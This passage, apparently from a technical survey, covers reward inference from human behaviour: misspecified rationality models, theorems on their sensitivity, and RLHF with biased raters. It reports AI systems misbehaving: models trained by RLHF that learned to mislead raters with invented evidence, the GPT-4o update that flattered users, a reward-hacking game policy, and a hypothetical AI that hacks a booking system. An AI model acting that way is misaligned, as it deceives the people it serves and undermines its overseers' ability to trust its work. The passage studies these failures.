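| Known rewards (Shah and colleagues) | People make the same mistakes in tasks with known rewards as in tasks with unknown ones | Pay people by fixed rules in several kinds of task, train on some kinds, and hide the rules of the others from the learner |
| Near-optimal start (Shah and colleagues) | People plan nearly optimally | Measure how much of the available pay they earn, and whether the learner misreads those who earn least |
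| Behaviour to reward (Schwarzer and colleagues) | New people and tasks resemble the labelled ones, and the labels are right | Test on groups of people and kinds of task that were absent from the training data, and compare labels from independent sources |
| No-regret learner (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | People's average loss falls to zero | Let people choose repeatedly among options with hidden payoffs, and see whether the loss levels off above zero |
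| Learner who converges to Boltzmann choice (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | People's estimates become accurate, and β is known and constant | In the same experiment, ask people what they think each option pays, and estimate β separately for early and late choices |

All of these checks require rewards that the experimenter knows without inferring them from the behaviour under test. Money is imperfect because 20 dollars may be worth less than twice as much as 10 to the person who receives it. Filan suggested paying in lottery tickets. Two tickets give twice the chance of the prize, so they are worth exactly twice as much as one to anyone who maximises expected utility. But this relies on people weighing probabilities correctly, and they are known to make mistakes in doing so. Participants may also care about finishing early or looking clever, and the experimenter would count the effects of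 those wishes as mistakes.

A method that works on paid tasks could still fail elsewhere. Shah and colleagues say it is a very strong assumption that people plan the same way across tasks, because people probably use different rules of thumb for different kinds of problem. Experimenters can set the rewards in puzzles and simple games, but preference learning is most needed for decisions such as how to run a company or plan a city. Training on one kind of paid task and testing on a very different kind would at least show how well a learned mistake model generalizes.

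## Measuring the damage done by a wrong mistake model

No mistake model matches people exactly, so anyone who relies on one has to find out whether its errors matter. The model may be wrong about how reliably a person chooses, how far ahead she looks, what she believes or which options she notices. Some of these errors change none of the learner's decisions, while others reverse them.

### A wrong β and a toll

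Suppose the commuter who drives over the bridge on 80% of mornings does prefer it, and her slips are random. As before, if β is 1, the bridge is better for her by 1.386 units of utility. If β is 4, the gap is a quarter of that, 0.347, since someone that reliable would take the bridge on 99.6% of mornings if the gap were 1.386. In both cases, a learner choosing for her should take the bridge.

Then the city introduces a bridge toll that costs her 0.7 units of utility. If the gap is 1.386, the bridge is still better by 0.686 and the learner should pay the toll, but if the gap is 0.347, the ring road is better by 0.353 and the learner should take it instead. To choose correctly, the learner only needs to determine whether β is below 1.98, the value at which the gap equals the toll.

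### How good predictions hide the error

Before the toll, both values of β predict her behaviour perfectly. A learner with the wrong β adjusts its estimates of her utilities until its predictions match her behaviour, which moves the error into the reward function. The same can happen with other kinds of misspecification, and a more flexible reward function can compensate for more of them.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because she hasn't noticed the cheaper, larger packet. A learner that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging. That inference might even improve the learner's predictions of her next purchase, although it is wrong about what she wants.

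The error would show up if someone gave the mistake model the commuter's true utilities and compared its predictions with her behaviour. If her β is really 4 and her utility gap is 0.347, a model that assumes β = 1 and is given the true gap predicts that she takes the bridge on 58.6% of mornings, when she actually takes it on 80%. But this comparison requires her true utilities, which the learner is trying to find out.

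### When a better model guarantees a better inference

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, used this comparison to measure how wrong a mistake model is. In each state they calculated the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

KL = Σ π\*(a) × log(π\*(a) / π̃(a))

Here π\*(a) is the probability that the person takes action a, and π̃(a) is the probability the assumed model gives that action under the same reward function. The divergence is zero if the two always agree. They measured the error in the inferred reward as the squared distance between its parameters and the true ones.

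Their first result is that any data set from a task with a continuous range of actions could have come from a person who differs arbitrarily little from the assumed model in every state, but whose true reward is far from the one the learner infers. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a reward parameter θ determines which end of the range she likes. Her θ is close to 0, so she prefers low numbers, but she is also about a billion times more likely than the model assumes to pick a number in a tiny interval around 1. If the learner's only data point is a choice of 1, it infers that θ is close to 1.

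Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely, because the construction puts the bias exactly at the actions in the data. If the interval is a trillionth wide, for instance, she picks a number inside it less than once in a thousand choices.

They then proved a more encouraging result under two conditions. One reward function must fit the data better than any other, and the logarithm of each action's probability must be strongly concave in the reward parameters, both for the person and for the model. Roughly, this second condition means that if an action becomes less likely as a parameter rises, it can't become more likely again as the parameter rises further. Under these conditions,

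expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The average is over the states the person visits, under her true reward function. The number c measures how sharply the fit worsens as the parameters move away from their best values.

The bound can be informative or empty, as the commuter shows. Suppose the learner assumes β = 1 and knows that her utility gap is between 0 and 1.386:

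| Her real β | KL divergence at her true utilities | Squared error in the inferred gap | Largest error the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.0013 | 0.0159 | 0.0163 |
| 4 | 0.104 | 1.08 | 3.34 |

The bound is almost exact for the small mistake but useless for the large one, because no squared error in this range can exceed 1.92.

Hong and colleagues also bounded the divergence caused by particular biases. If the learner assumes the wrong discount factor, the divergence is at most proportional to the size of that error, though the constant of proportionality can be large. For example, with two actions, rewards of at most 1, and a true discount factor of 0.91 that the learner takes to be 0.90, their bound is 4.4.

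The concavity condition can fail in simple problems. In one example they found on a three-by-three grid, moving up is best when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. They warn that someone who relied on the bound in such a case could get a catastrophically bad inference without knowing it.

### Which deviations are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which departures from an assumed model do no harm, even with unlimited data, rather than how large the error can be. Their strict standard requires the inferred reward function to rank all policies in the same order as the true one. A looser standard requires only that the two reward functions have the same best policies.

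Under the strict standard, the only acceptable error in the Boltzmann model is a wrong β. A wrong β multiplies all the inferred utilities by the same positive number, which leaves their order unchanged. The wrong β still changed the decision about the toll because the learner was given the toll's cost instead of inferring it from her behaviour, so that cost was not rescaled with the inferred utilities.

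The looser standard is much easier to meet, because the Boltzmann model correctly identifies the best policies for anyone who takes every action at least occasionally and the best actions most often. For example, someone might take the better road on 60% of mornings, however much time it saves. A Boltzmann learner would misjudge how much this person cares about time but would still choose the right road. The commuter who is wrong about the ring road doesn't meet this condition, because she usually takes the road that is worse for her.

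A learner that assumes optimal behaviour tolerates no misspecification under either standard. None of the usual models tolerates a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of how actions change the environment. Skalse and Abate presumed at the time that if both were nearly right, the inferred reward function would be too, and left that question for later.

### How a tiny error can mislead a learner

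Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, then found that a nearly correct mistake model may not be good enough. They compared reward functions using a distance called STARC, which removes differences that don't affect the ranking of policies, rescales both functions to the same size and takes half the distance between them. The STARC distance is 0 if the functions rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A reward function that ranks all policies equally is at a distance of 0.5 from any function that does not. A small STARC distance guarantees that optimising one function loses little reward under the other, relative to the difference between the best and worst policies.

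By this measure, any error in the discount factor, however small, can lead to a distance of 0.5 or more. This holds for any model whose predictions stay the same when rewards are moved between earlier and later steps and adjusted to compensate exactly for discounting. The optimal and Boltzmann models both have this property.

Suppose a driver with a discount factor of 0.91 can take a direct road, which is worth 1 to her, or a detour in two stages, each worth 0. A learner assumes that her discount factor is 0.90. These two reward functions predict the same behaviour under its assumption:

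| | Direct road | First stage of detour | Second stage of detour | Value of detour at 0.90 | Value of detour at 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her true rewards | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An alternative that fits equally well | 1 | −180 | +200 | 0 | 2 |

If the learner settles on the alternative and someone later corrects the discount factor to 0.91, the learner will send her on the detour.

The smaller the error in the discount factor, the more extreme the alternative reward function has to be. With an error of 0.001, the reward for the second stage would have to exceed 1,000 to make the detour look better. A learner whose prior favoured modest rewards would be unlikely to choose such a function. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis concerns the worst case, and that ruling out some reward functions in advance could avoid that case if the true one remains.

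They found the same sensitivity to errors about the environment. In a version of their example, a robot is on a slippery floor. When it tries to move right, it goes straight right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. One reward function might give 1 for each of these movements. Another might give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so they explain a demonstration on this floor equally well. On a floor with good grip, where the robot always goes straight, the first function rewards moving right and the second penalises it.

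A further theorem shows that no model in which small changes in reward cause only small changes in behaviour, such as the Boltzmann model, can guarantee a STARC distance below 1 if the observed policy is even slightly off. With β = 1, a person who prefers the bridge by 0.01 takes it on 50.25% of mornings, and one who prefers the ring road by 0.01 takes the bridge on 49.75%. A learner could easily confuse the two, although their preferences are opposite. Either person would lose only 0.01 a morning by taking the wrong route, but the STARC distance is the largest possible because it doesn't depend on how much is at stake overall.

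### Why the theorems reach different verdicts

The two groups measure different things and make different assumptions:

| | Hong and colleagues | Skalse and Abate |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the mistake model | KL divergence, averaged over the states the person visits | Any small difference in policy, or in a parameter such as the discount factor |
| Error in the reward function | Squared distance between parameters | STARC distance |
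| Reward functions that fit the data | One fits best | Several may fit equally well, and the learner may choose any of them |
| Further condition | Strong log-concavity | None of this kind |
| What the result covers | The average over data sets | The worst case over reward functions |
| Verdict | Better models guarantee better inferences | Very mild misspecification can cause very large errors |

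The treatment of a wrong discount factor shows most directly how these assumptions matter. Hong and colleagues require a single best-fitting reward function, which excludes alternatives such as the one with −180 and +200. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems violate this requirement. They also object to using the squared distance between parameters, because it can be tiny for two reward functions that rank policies in opposite orders and huge for two that rank them identically.

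So which result applies depends on how much someone knows about the reward beforehand. If the learner only has to find one number, such as the place where a pilot wants to land, the more optimistic theorem may well apply. If it has to infer what a resident wants her city to be like, many reward functions are likely to fit the data, and there is less reason to trust the bound. Even then, the pessimistic theorems prove only that a bad answer is possible. They don't establish how often a sensible learner would choose it.

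### Experiments with simulated and real errors

Hong and colleagues tested their bound on problems with a single unknown reward parameter. In three small gridworlds, the learner had to infer the value of a goal that was harder to reach than a nearby alternative. The simulated demonstrators either underestimated the chance of slipping or cared too little about later rewards. In the video game Lunar Lander, the learner had to infer the position of the landing pad. The simulated pilots either misjudged the power of their engines or had not finished learning to fly. In every test, the reward error rose with the divergence, but less than proportionally.

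They also collected flights from ten people, who often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. A network trained to imitate these flights then served as the demonstrator. As the researchers moved the assumed model from near-optimal flying towards this imitation, the error in the inferred position fell. The imitation is a better test than an invented bias because it contains errors that nobody had to specify in advance. But the learner had to infer only the position of a landing pad, so it couldn't make the kind of mistake in which large rewards cancel each other out.

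*Human irrationality* found that biased behaviour can reveal more about what someone wants than rational behaviour does, if the learner knows the bias. A perfectly rational commuter would take the bridge every morning whether her gap was 0.347 or 1.386, so a learner couldn't tell from her choices whether to pay the toll. If she is Boltzmann-rational with a known β, the learner can work out the size of the gap from how often she doesn't take the bridge.

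A driving simulation showed the same effect with planning horizons. The simulated driver wanted to merge between two slower cars while keeping her speed up. With a horizon of seven steps, she merged the same way however much she cared about speed. With a horizon of three or five steps, she left the road to overtake the car in front if she cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise. The learner always knew the horizon. The table's second column comes from a test in which the learner had four candidate reward functions, and the last two columns come from a method that estimated the reward weights directly.

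| Steps the driver looks ahead | Typical probability given to her true reward function | Similarity of estimated and true weights | Return from optimising the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 44% | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 25% | 0.350 | 0.856 |

A similarity of 1 means the weights have the right proportions, and a return of 1 is the best possible. At seven steps, the learner did no better than guessing among the four candidates. The most accurate weights did not produce the best driving, so measuring the similarity between reward functions does not replace checking what a learner would do.

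The benefit disappears if the learner has the wrong kind of mistake model. When *Human irrationality* applied a Boltzmann model with β = 10 to demonstrators with other biases, the damage was much greater than any difference between the biases. In some cases the learner would have done better to keep its prior and ignore the behaviour.

Learners that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often did better than learners that used the Boltzmann assumption. A learner could even confuse two forms of short-sightedness, a fixed planning horizon and steep discounting, and still do better. These results seem more hopeful than the theorems about discount factors, but the learners chose from a small set of candidate reward functions, which probably left out most of the extreme alternatives that the theorems rely on.

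### Options the person never considered

A learner can have the right formula for how a person chooses and still be wrong about which options she had. Freedman and colleagues tested this in four gridworlds containing lava and a goal. The simulated person gave the best demonstration in her set of options, and the learner interpreted it as a choice from a different set. The researchers measured regret as the return lost compared with a learner that knew her real options.

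Median regret was zero for each of the five kinds of mismatch tested, so the error often made no difference to the chosen route. Average regret varied more. It was highest when the person's set lacked the best option and her set and the one the learner assumed each contained options missing from the other. Regret in this case could be ten times as large as in the worst cases of two closely related mismatches. At the extreme, the person's choice was the worst option in the learner's assumed set under her true reward function, so the learner concluded that she wanted the opposite.

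In a fifth gridworld, the person mistakenly but plausibly thought that every demonstration had to end at the goal, so she took a long route there through lava. The learner assumed that she had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava but ended elsewhere. This one extra option in the learner's model caused a regret of 0.666.

Freedman and colleagues also proved that some mismatches cancel out on average. Suppose the person would make the same choice from either set, and each pair of sets is as likely as the same pair with the roles reversed. Any loss from one arrangement then equals the gain from its reverse, so the expected regret is zero. A designer can't count on this because people's oversights are not random. For example, shoppers probably miss the dull packet far more often than the flashy one.

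### Checks before relying on the inferred reward

The simplest check is to simulate people whose true utilities are known, give each a different bias, and run the learner on their behaviour. Its score should be the value lost by its recommendations, since small differences in reward can matter a lot or not at all. For the toll, this means simulating commuters who all take the bridge on 80% of mornings but differ in β:

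| Real β | True gap | Loss from paying the toll | Loss from refusing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.386 | 0 | 0.686 |
| 2 | 0.693 | 0.007 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.347 | 0.353 | 0 |

Confusing β = 2 with β = 1 means paying a toll that isn't worth it, but the loss is only 0.007 a trip. Confusing β = 1 with β = 4 loses 0.686. The simulated people should also include some who hold false beliefs or overlook options, because varying β alone would not reveal those problems.

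For a real person, whose utilities are unknown, a practitioner can run the inference under several plausible mistake models and compare the actions they recommend. If they all recommend the bridge when there is no toll, the practitioner doesn't need to know which model is right for that decision. If they disagree about the toll, that question needs more evidence. Agreement is reassuring only if the models make different kinds of assumptions. The practitioner can also check the inferred rewards, as Skalse and Abate recommend. Rewards of −180 and +200 for two stages of a short detour, for example, would look suspicious.

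The practitioner should then test the models on a situation that was not in the original data. With the toll in place, β = 1 predicts that the commuter takes the bridge on 66.5% of mornings, and β = 4 predicts 19.6%. If one of these values is right, checking whether she takes the bridge on at least five of the next ten mornings will identify it more than nine times out of ten. If she takes the bridge more often than before, neither value can explain it, and the practitioner should look for a different kind of mistake model.

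Changing the environment also tests the policy that a learner derives from the inferred reward. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) combined demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and emergency stops, using a separate formula for how each depends on the reward. In the formula for stops, a supervisor is more likely to intervene the more value the agent has already lost through poor actions, and recent losses can count for more. They report that rewards inferred from several types of feedback produced policies that coped better with changes to the environment than rewards inferred from one type.

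This is evidence that varied feedback helps, but the researchers simulated the feedback and tested a change in the environment rather than a wrong mistake model. Their method also treats the types of feedback as independent once the reward is fixed. If one false belief affected a person's demonstrations, ratings and stops alike, the learner would count the same mistake several times and become too confident. To test for this, a practitioner could give the simulated person one false belief that affects all her feedback, and check whether adding more types of feedback makes the learner more certain of the wrong answer.

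## Learning from ratings and rankings, and the errors of those who give them

People can often judge work they could not have done themselves. A diner can tell that one soup is better than another without being able to cook either. Demonstrations show a learner what a person managed to do. If she also rates or ranks attempts, the learner can find out which ones come closer to what she wants and search for attempts she would rank higher than any she has seen.

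The learner is then affected less by her clumsiness and more by her misjudgements. In Bayes' rule, the behaviour B is a rating or a choice between two attempts, so the mistake model P(B | R) has to describe how a judge who wants R would rate or choose between attempts. She may overlook an error, fall for a confident tone or misunderstand what the system did. A learner that ignores these possibilities will aim for whatever earns her approval, even when she has misjudged it.

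### The formula for paired comparisons

Most systems that learn from comparisons use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

This is Boltzmann rationality for two options. The Boltzmann formula gives A the probability exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))), and dividing the top and bottom by exp(r(A)) produces the sigmoid. Setting β to 1 for every comparison only fixes the scale of the rewards. Two equally good answers each win half the time, and an answer whose reward is 3 higher than the other's wins 95% of the time.

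Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots, builds on this formula. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, describe three steps:

1. People compare pairs of outputs and pick the better one in each pair.
2. A neural network called the reward model learns to score outputs. Its training minimises the average of −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), so that the scores predict people's choices.
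3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model until its outputs earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

Like any Boltzmann model, the formula treats errors as random slips. Suppose raters see many pairs of equally good answers in which one is 100 words longer, and they pick the longer one 60% of the time. The reward model fits these choices best by giving the extra 100 words a bonus of log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. If the bonus grows linearly with length, 500 extra words add 2.03 to the score, as much as an improvement that 88% of raters would prefer. A language model trained on these scores will learn to pad its answers. Collecting more ratings would only make the estimate of the bonus more precise.

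### Learning good play from ranked bad play

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) showed that a learner can watch poor attempts at a video game, given only their ranking, and learn to play much better. The method, T-REX, trains a network to assign a reward to each moment of play so that higher-ranked attempts have higher totals. It applies the Bradley-Terry formula to short clips, each given the rank of the attempt it came from. Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy with the highest learned reward.

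A ranking rules out reward functions that demonstrations alone cannot, such as a reward of zero everywhere, which can't explain why one attempt ranks above another. Syed and Schapire had to specify in advance which features are good, and a ranking makes that unnecessary. If attempts that overtake 30, 20 and 10 cars are ranked in that order from best to worst, a simple reward function that fits the ranking also favours overtaking 500. The learner has to assume that the trend continues beyond the attempts it has seen.

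In the main tests, the demonstrators were programs that had not finished learning to play. Brown and colleagues ranked 12 of the programs' attempts at each game by true score and hid the scores from the learner. The table gives T-REX's average score in the best of three training runs.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
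| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games, but it did not always learn the right reward when it scored well. In Q\*bert, the learned reward tracked the true score poorly for good play, and the policy earned its points by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge, which no demonstration had shown. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games in which neither side won clearly. When novice human players supplied the demonstrations, again ranked by true score, T-REX beat the best of them in three of five games.

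These rankings contained no errors, so Brown and colleagues also tested rankings that did. In a simulation of a hopping robot, they randomly swapped neighbouring attempts in the ranking, and T-REX still worked with up to about 15% of pairs in the wrong order. They then asked online workers to compare videos of the games and took the most common of six votes on each pair. The resulting rankings were right for 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX beat the demonstrator in five games, down from seven with the error-free rankings.

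Swapping neighbours in a ranking is a mild error, because it mostly confuses attempts of similar quality, which is where mistakes are most likely under the Bradley-Terry formula. It doesn't test what would happen if, for example, workers always favoured longer games.

In a further test, Brown and colleagues replaced the judge with the assumption that later attempts were better than earlier ones. On the simulated robots, this worked about as well as the true ranking in most cases. The assumption is a mistake model for someone who improves with practice, and it would fail for the commuter who never finds out that the ring road is faster.

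### Summaries that people preferred to human ones

Stiennon and colleagues used RLHF to train models to summarise Reddit posts, to which users often add a short summary of their own. They collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on these comparisons to the users' own 61% of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times larger, which had only learned to imitate the users, just 43% of the time. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on the comparisons did better still. Its summaries tended to be longer, but after the researchers controlled for length, labellers still preferred them to the users' about 65% of the time.

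This is good evidence that judgements can help a learner outperform its demonstrators, although the demonstrators were ordinary users who had no reason to write with the labellers' criteria in mind.

The reward model assumed that labellers were equally reliable and made only random errors. Stiennon and colleagues tried to make this assumption roughly true by reducing the errors labellers made. In an earlier project, labellers had given high marks to summaries that researchers thought poor. This time the researchers trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their work. Labellers agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, and researchers agreed with each other on 73%. The labellers had therefore adopted the researchers' standards, but agreement can't reveal mistakes that both groups make.

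A preference for length remained in the reward model. Labellers made small edits to improve summaries, and other people compared the edited summaries with the originals. When the edit shortened a summary, people chose the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The model therefore favoured length more than people did, so correcting for the raters' own bias would probably not have been enough.

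### Supervisors who know less than the learner

Researchers can check a short summary by reading the post. For a million lines of code, the judge may know less than the system she is judging. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem by letting a weak language model take the judge's place. They trained a small model on correct labels and used it to label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much stronger model on the small model's labels and measured

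gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

where the ceiling is the strong model's performance when it learns from correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on 22 sets of language tasks. Adding a training term that encouraged confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. The method worked poorly for predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer, the task closest to preference learning.

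Burns and colleagues reasoned that a strong model already represents most of what it needs for these tasks, so weak labels only have to draw that knowledge out. They stressed that the supervisor's errors depended on the example rather than being uniform noise. The approach therefore relies on the real task being easier for the student to learn than the supervisor's errors. The confidence term also lets the student favor its own predictions over the labels.

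They gave two reasons why this might not carry over to human judges. Future models will probably represent human behaviour well, which would make human errors easier to copy than the small model's errors were. GPT-4's earlier training data also included many human-level answers, whereas nobody has written superhuman answers to train a future model on. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) later derived bounds on the student's errors and concluded that the supervisor has to be fairly accurate and well calibrated, and that too much training on weak labels makes the student fit the mistakes in them.

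### When training makes raters worse

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how accurately people judge a model's outputs before and after RLHF. They used two tasks with known answers so they could check the ratings. In one, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, it wrote a program, and student programmers had ten minutes to decide whether the program worked. Raters earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

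| Task and reward used in training | Change in approval | Raters' verdicts that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward learned from general chatbot comparisons | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, reward learned from ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

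The share of correct outputs hardly changed, so the rise in approval came mostly from raters' mistakes. The question-answering models had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence for wrong answers. The programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the errors people usually look for.

In the second row, raters were wrong more often than right after training. Boltzmann rationality can't produce that for any β of zero or more, because even a rater choosing at random (β = 0) would be right half the time. A mistake model fitted to the same raters before training would also have underestimated their later error rate, because that rate depended on which outputs they saw, and training had shifted the outputs towards ones they misjudged.

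The models were small by current standards, and raters with more time would have caught more errors. The programming reward was a substitute for human ratings, based on the researchers' observation that raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. But the second question-answering reward came from evaluators who had no time limit, so giving the people who supply the training data more time does not necessarily prevent the problem.

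OpenAI described a related failure in ChatGPT. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. According to the company, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update because its standard evaluations and a small user trial looked good. The trial was a poor check on this error, because users who like agreeable answers would like them in a trial too. This account is OpenAI's own diagnosis, and it does not separate the effect of the thumbs ratings from the effects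 of the other changes.

People disagree about how much harm such errors could do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argues that they would be lethal in a sufficiently powerful system. Raters' errors are systematic, so the best predictor of their ratings also predicts the errors and gives high scores to outcomes that people would wrongly approve. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a forum dialogue about this argument, one participant asked why a slightly inaccurate reward model should be catastrophic. The other replied that an approximation does no harm if it is roughly right everywhere, but that human ratings are wildly wrong in some situations.

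The first participant then suggested that enough varied examples might adequately define a concept such as happiness. The other agreed that an AI system would learn a human-like concept of happiness, but expected training on ratings to make the system pursue the ratings instead. Wen and colleagues' results support the view that training leads a model to the cases people misjudge, but experiments on reading questions and short programs provide little evidence of how bad the worst cases would be.

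### Crediting feedback to what the rater believed

In her 2024 talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind gives an example of a rater whose standards are fine but whose information is wrong. A user asks an AI to book a table at a full restaurant. The AI hacks the booking system and replaces someone else's reservation with hers. The user sees that she has a table and gives a thumbs-up, which she would not have done if she had known about the hacking. Dragan adds that a learner should stay uncertain about the reward function, but that this uncertainty does not protect it from systematically biased feedback.

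Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose crediting the rating to what the user believed had happened. They describe events by features, such as "the user has a table" and "someone else lost theirs". If R(ω) is how much the rater values feature ω, then

true value of the behaviour = Σ (how far ω was really present) × R(ω)

rating = Σ (how far the rater believed ω was present) × R(ω)

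A learner that knows what the rater believed can solve the second equation for R and use the answer in the first.

Lang and Forré's own example comes from an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Raters watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only between the ball and the camera. Suppose a rater scores two videos:

| Video | What happened | What she believes | Her score |
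|---|---|---|---|
| Hand in front of the ball | Near the ball, no grasp | Near the ball, grasp | 10 |
| Hand beside the ball, with a visible gap | Near the ball, no grasp | Near the ball, no grasp | 0 |

A learner that assumes her scores describe what happened averages them to 5 for two identical events, so it rewards the hand for hovering near the ball. A learner that uses her beliefs instead can infer from the second video that being near is worth 0, and then from the first that a grasp is worth 10. The first video alone would show only that the two features together are worth 10. Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if no such ambiguity about the value of behaviour remains. They proved that a model is complete when the rater's beliefs about what she observes are varied enough that combinations of them cover every mixture of features that can occur.

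This work is theoretical and has not yet been tested on people or AI systems. It assumes that value is a weighted sum of features and, in its main version, that the learner knows the rater's exact scores. It also assumes that the learner knows what the rater believes. That assumption is difficult to meet, so Lang and Forré weaken it. They allow the learner to use a different set of features if its model can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model allows. They suggest that the internal representations of large AI models might supply such features.

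The learner would still need evidence of the rater's beliefs besides her scores. A rater who thinks the ball is in the hand and another who likes to see the hand in front of the ball could both give the first video a 10.

### Giving suspect ratings less weight

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* leaves the raters' beliefs aside and changes how much each comparison counts. A second language model estimates D, the probability that a cognitive bias affected the rater's choice, and the comparison then gets its own rationality parameter:

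β = sigmoid(k × (θ − D))

Here θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to a half, and k sets how steeply it falls. The estimate depends on both the question and the rater's answer. In the Linda problem, people read about a politically active woman and tend to judge it more probable that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. This is an error, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. A rater who makes it gets a low β, while one who answers correctly keeps a high β.

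Using one β for all raters can't correct the error. Suppose three raters choose the biased answer to a question and one chooses the correct answer. With any fixed β, the fitted reward favours the biased answer. If β can vary between raters, the correct answer gets the higher reward as long as the β of the rater who chose it is more than three times that of each of the others. The same method would remove the length bonus of 0.405 if choices of the longer answer had two-thirds the β of choices of the shorter one. If their β were any lower, the reward model would favour short answers, so overestimating the bias also causes an error.

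The researchers tested the method on about 29,000 questions designed to provoke 29 kinds of bias. They simulated raters who chose the biased answer three times out of four and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on those choices. The model answered correctly 42.4% of the time before this training, 67.6% after training with a varying β, and about 1.7% after training with a fixed β. When the simulated raters chose the biased answer five times out of six, the model trained with a varying β was still correct 53.5% of the time.

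The size of the improvement depends on the bias detector's accuracy. For the 21 kinds of bias that the detector recognised with more than 85% accuracy, the method raised the share of correct answers by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four kinds on which its accuracy was below 55%, the gain was at most one point. The researchers also used questions with known answers to set θ and k and to correct the detector where it was consistently wrong.

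Textbook examples of bias have agreed correct answers, but many rating tasks do not. If a rater picks the longer of two essays, a bias detector needs a normative assumption to distinguish whether padding impressed her or she valued the detail. The researchers acknowledge a risk of paternalism when a language model overrides people's stated preferences.

### Close calls and hidden differences

Raters may split evenly because two answers are about equally good, or because an important difference is hard to notice. The Bradley-Terry formula treats these cases alike. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, separates them by giving each pair its own level of attention β and its own default η, such as a habit of picking the first or the longer answer:

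log-odds of choosing A over B = η + β × (r(A) − r(B))

Xing shows that uneven attention can reverse a ranking even if most raters judge every pair correctly. Suppose answers A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. Raters quickly see that C gets wrong a step that B gets right, but A uses an unfamiliar method that is hard to compare with either. Each pair receives 100 comparisons:

| Pair | True difference | Choices of the better answer |
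|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 60 |
| A and C | 2 | 60 |
| B and C | 1 | 88 |

A wins 120 comparisons in total, B wins 128 and C wins 52. When every pair has the same number of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by their total wins. It gives B a reward of 1.10, A 0.99 and C 0, so a system trained on these scores would choose B over the better answer.

Comparisons alone can't correct this. For any rewards, there are defaults η that reproduce the raters' choices exactly, which is a counterpart for ratings of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Even if the learner knows β and there are no defaults, it needs more comparisons when attention is low. The number needed to find out which of two answers is better grows roughly as 1/β², so halving the attention roughly quadruples the number.

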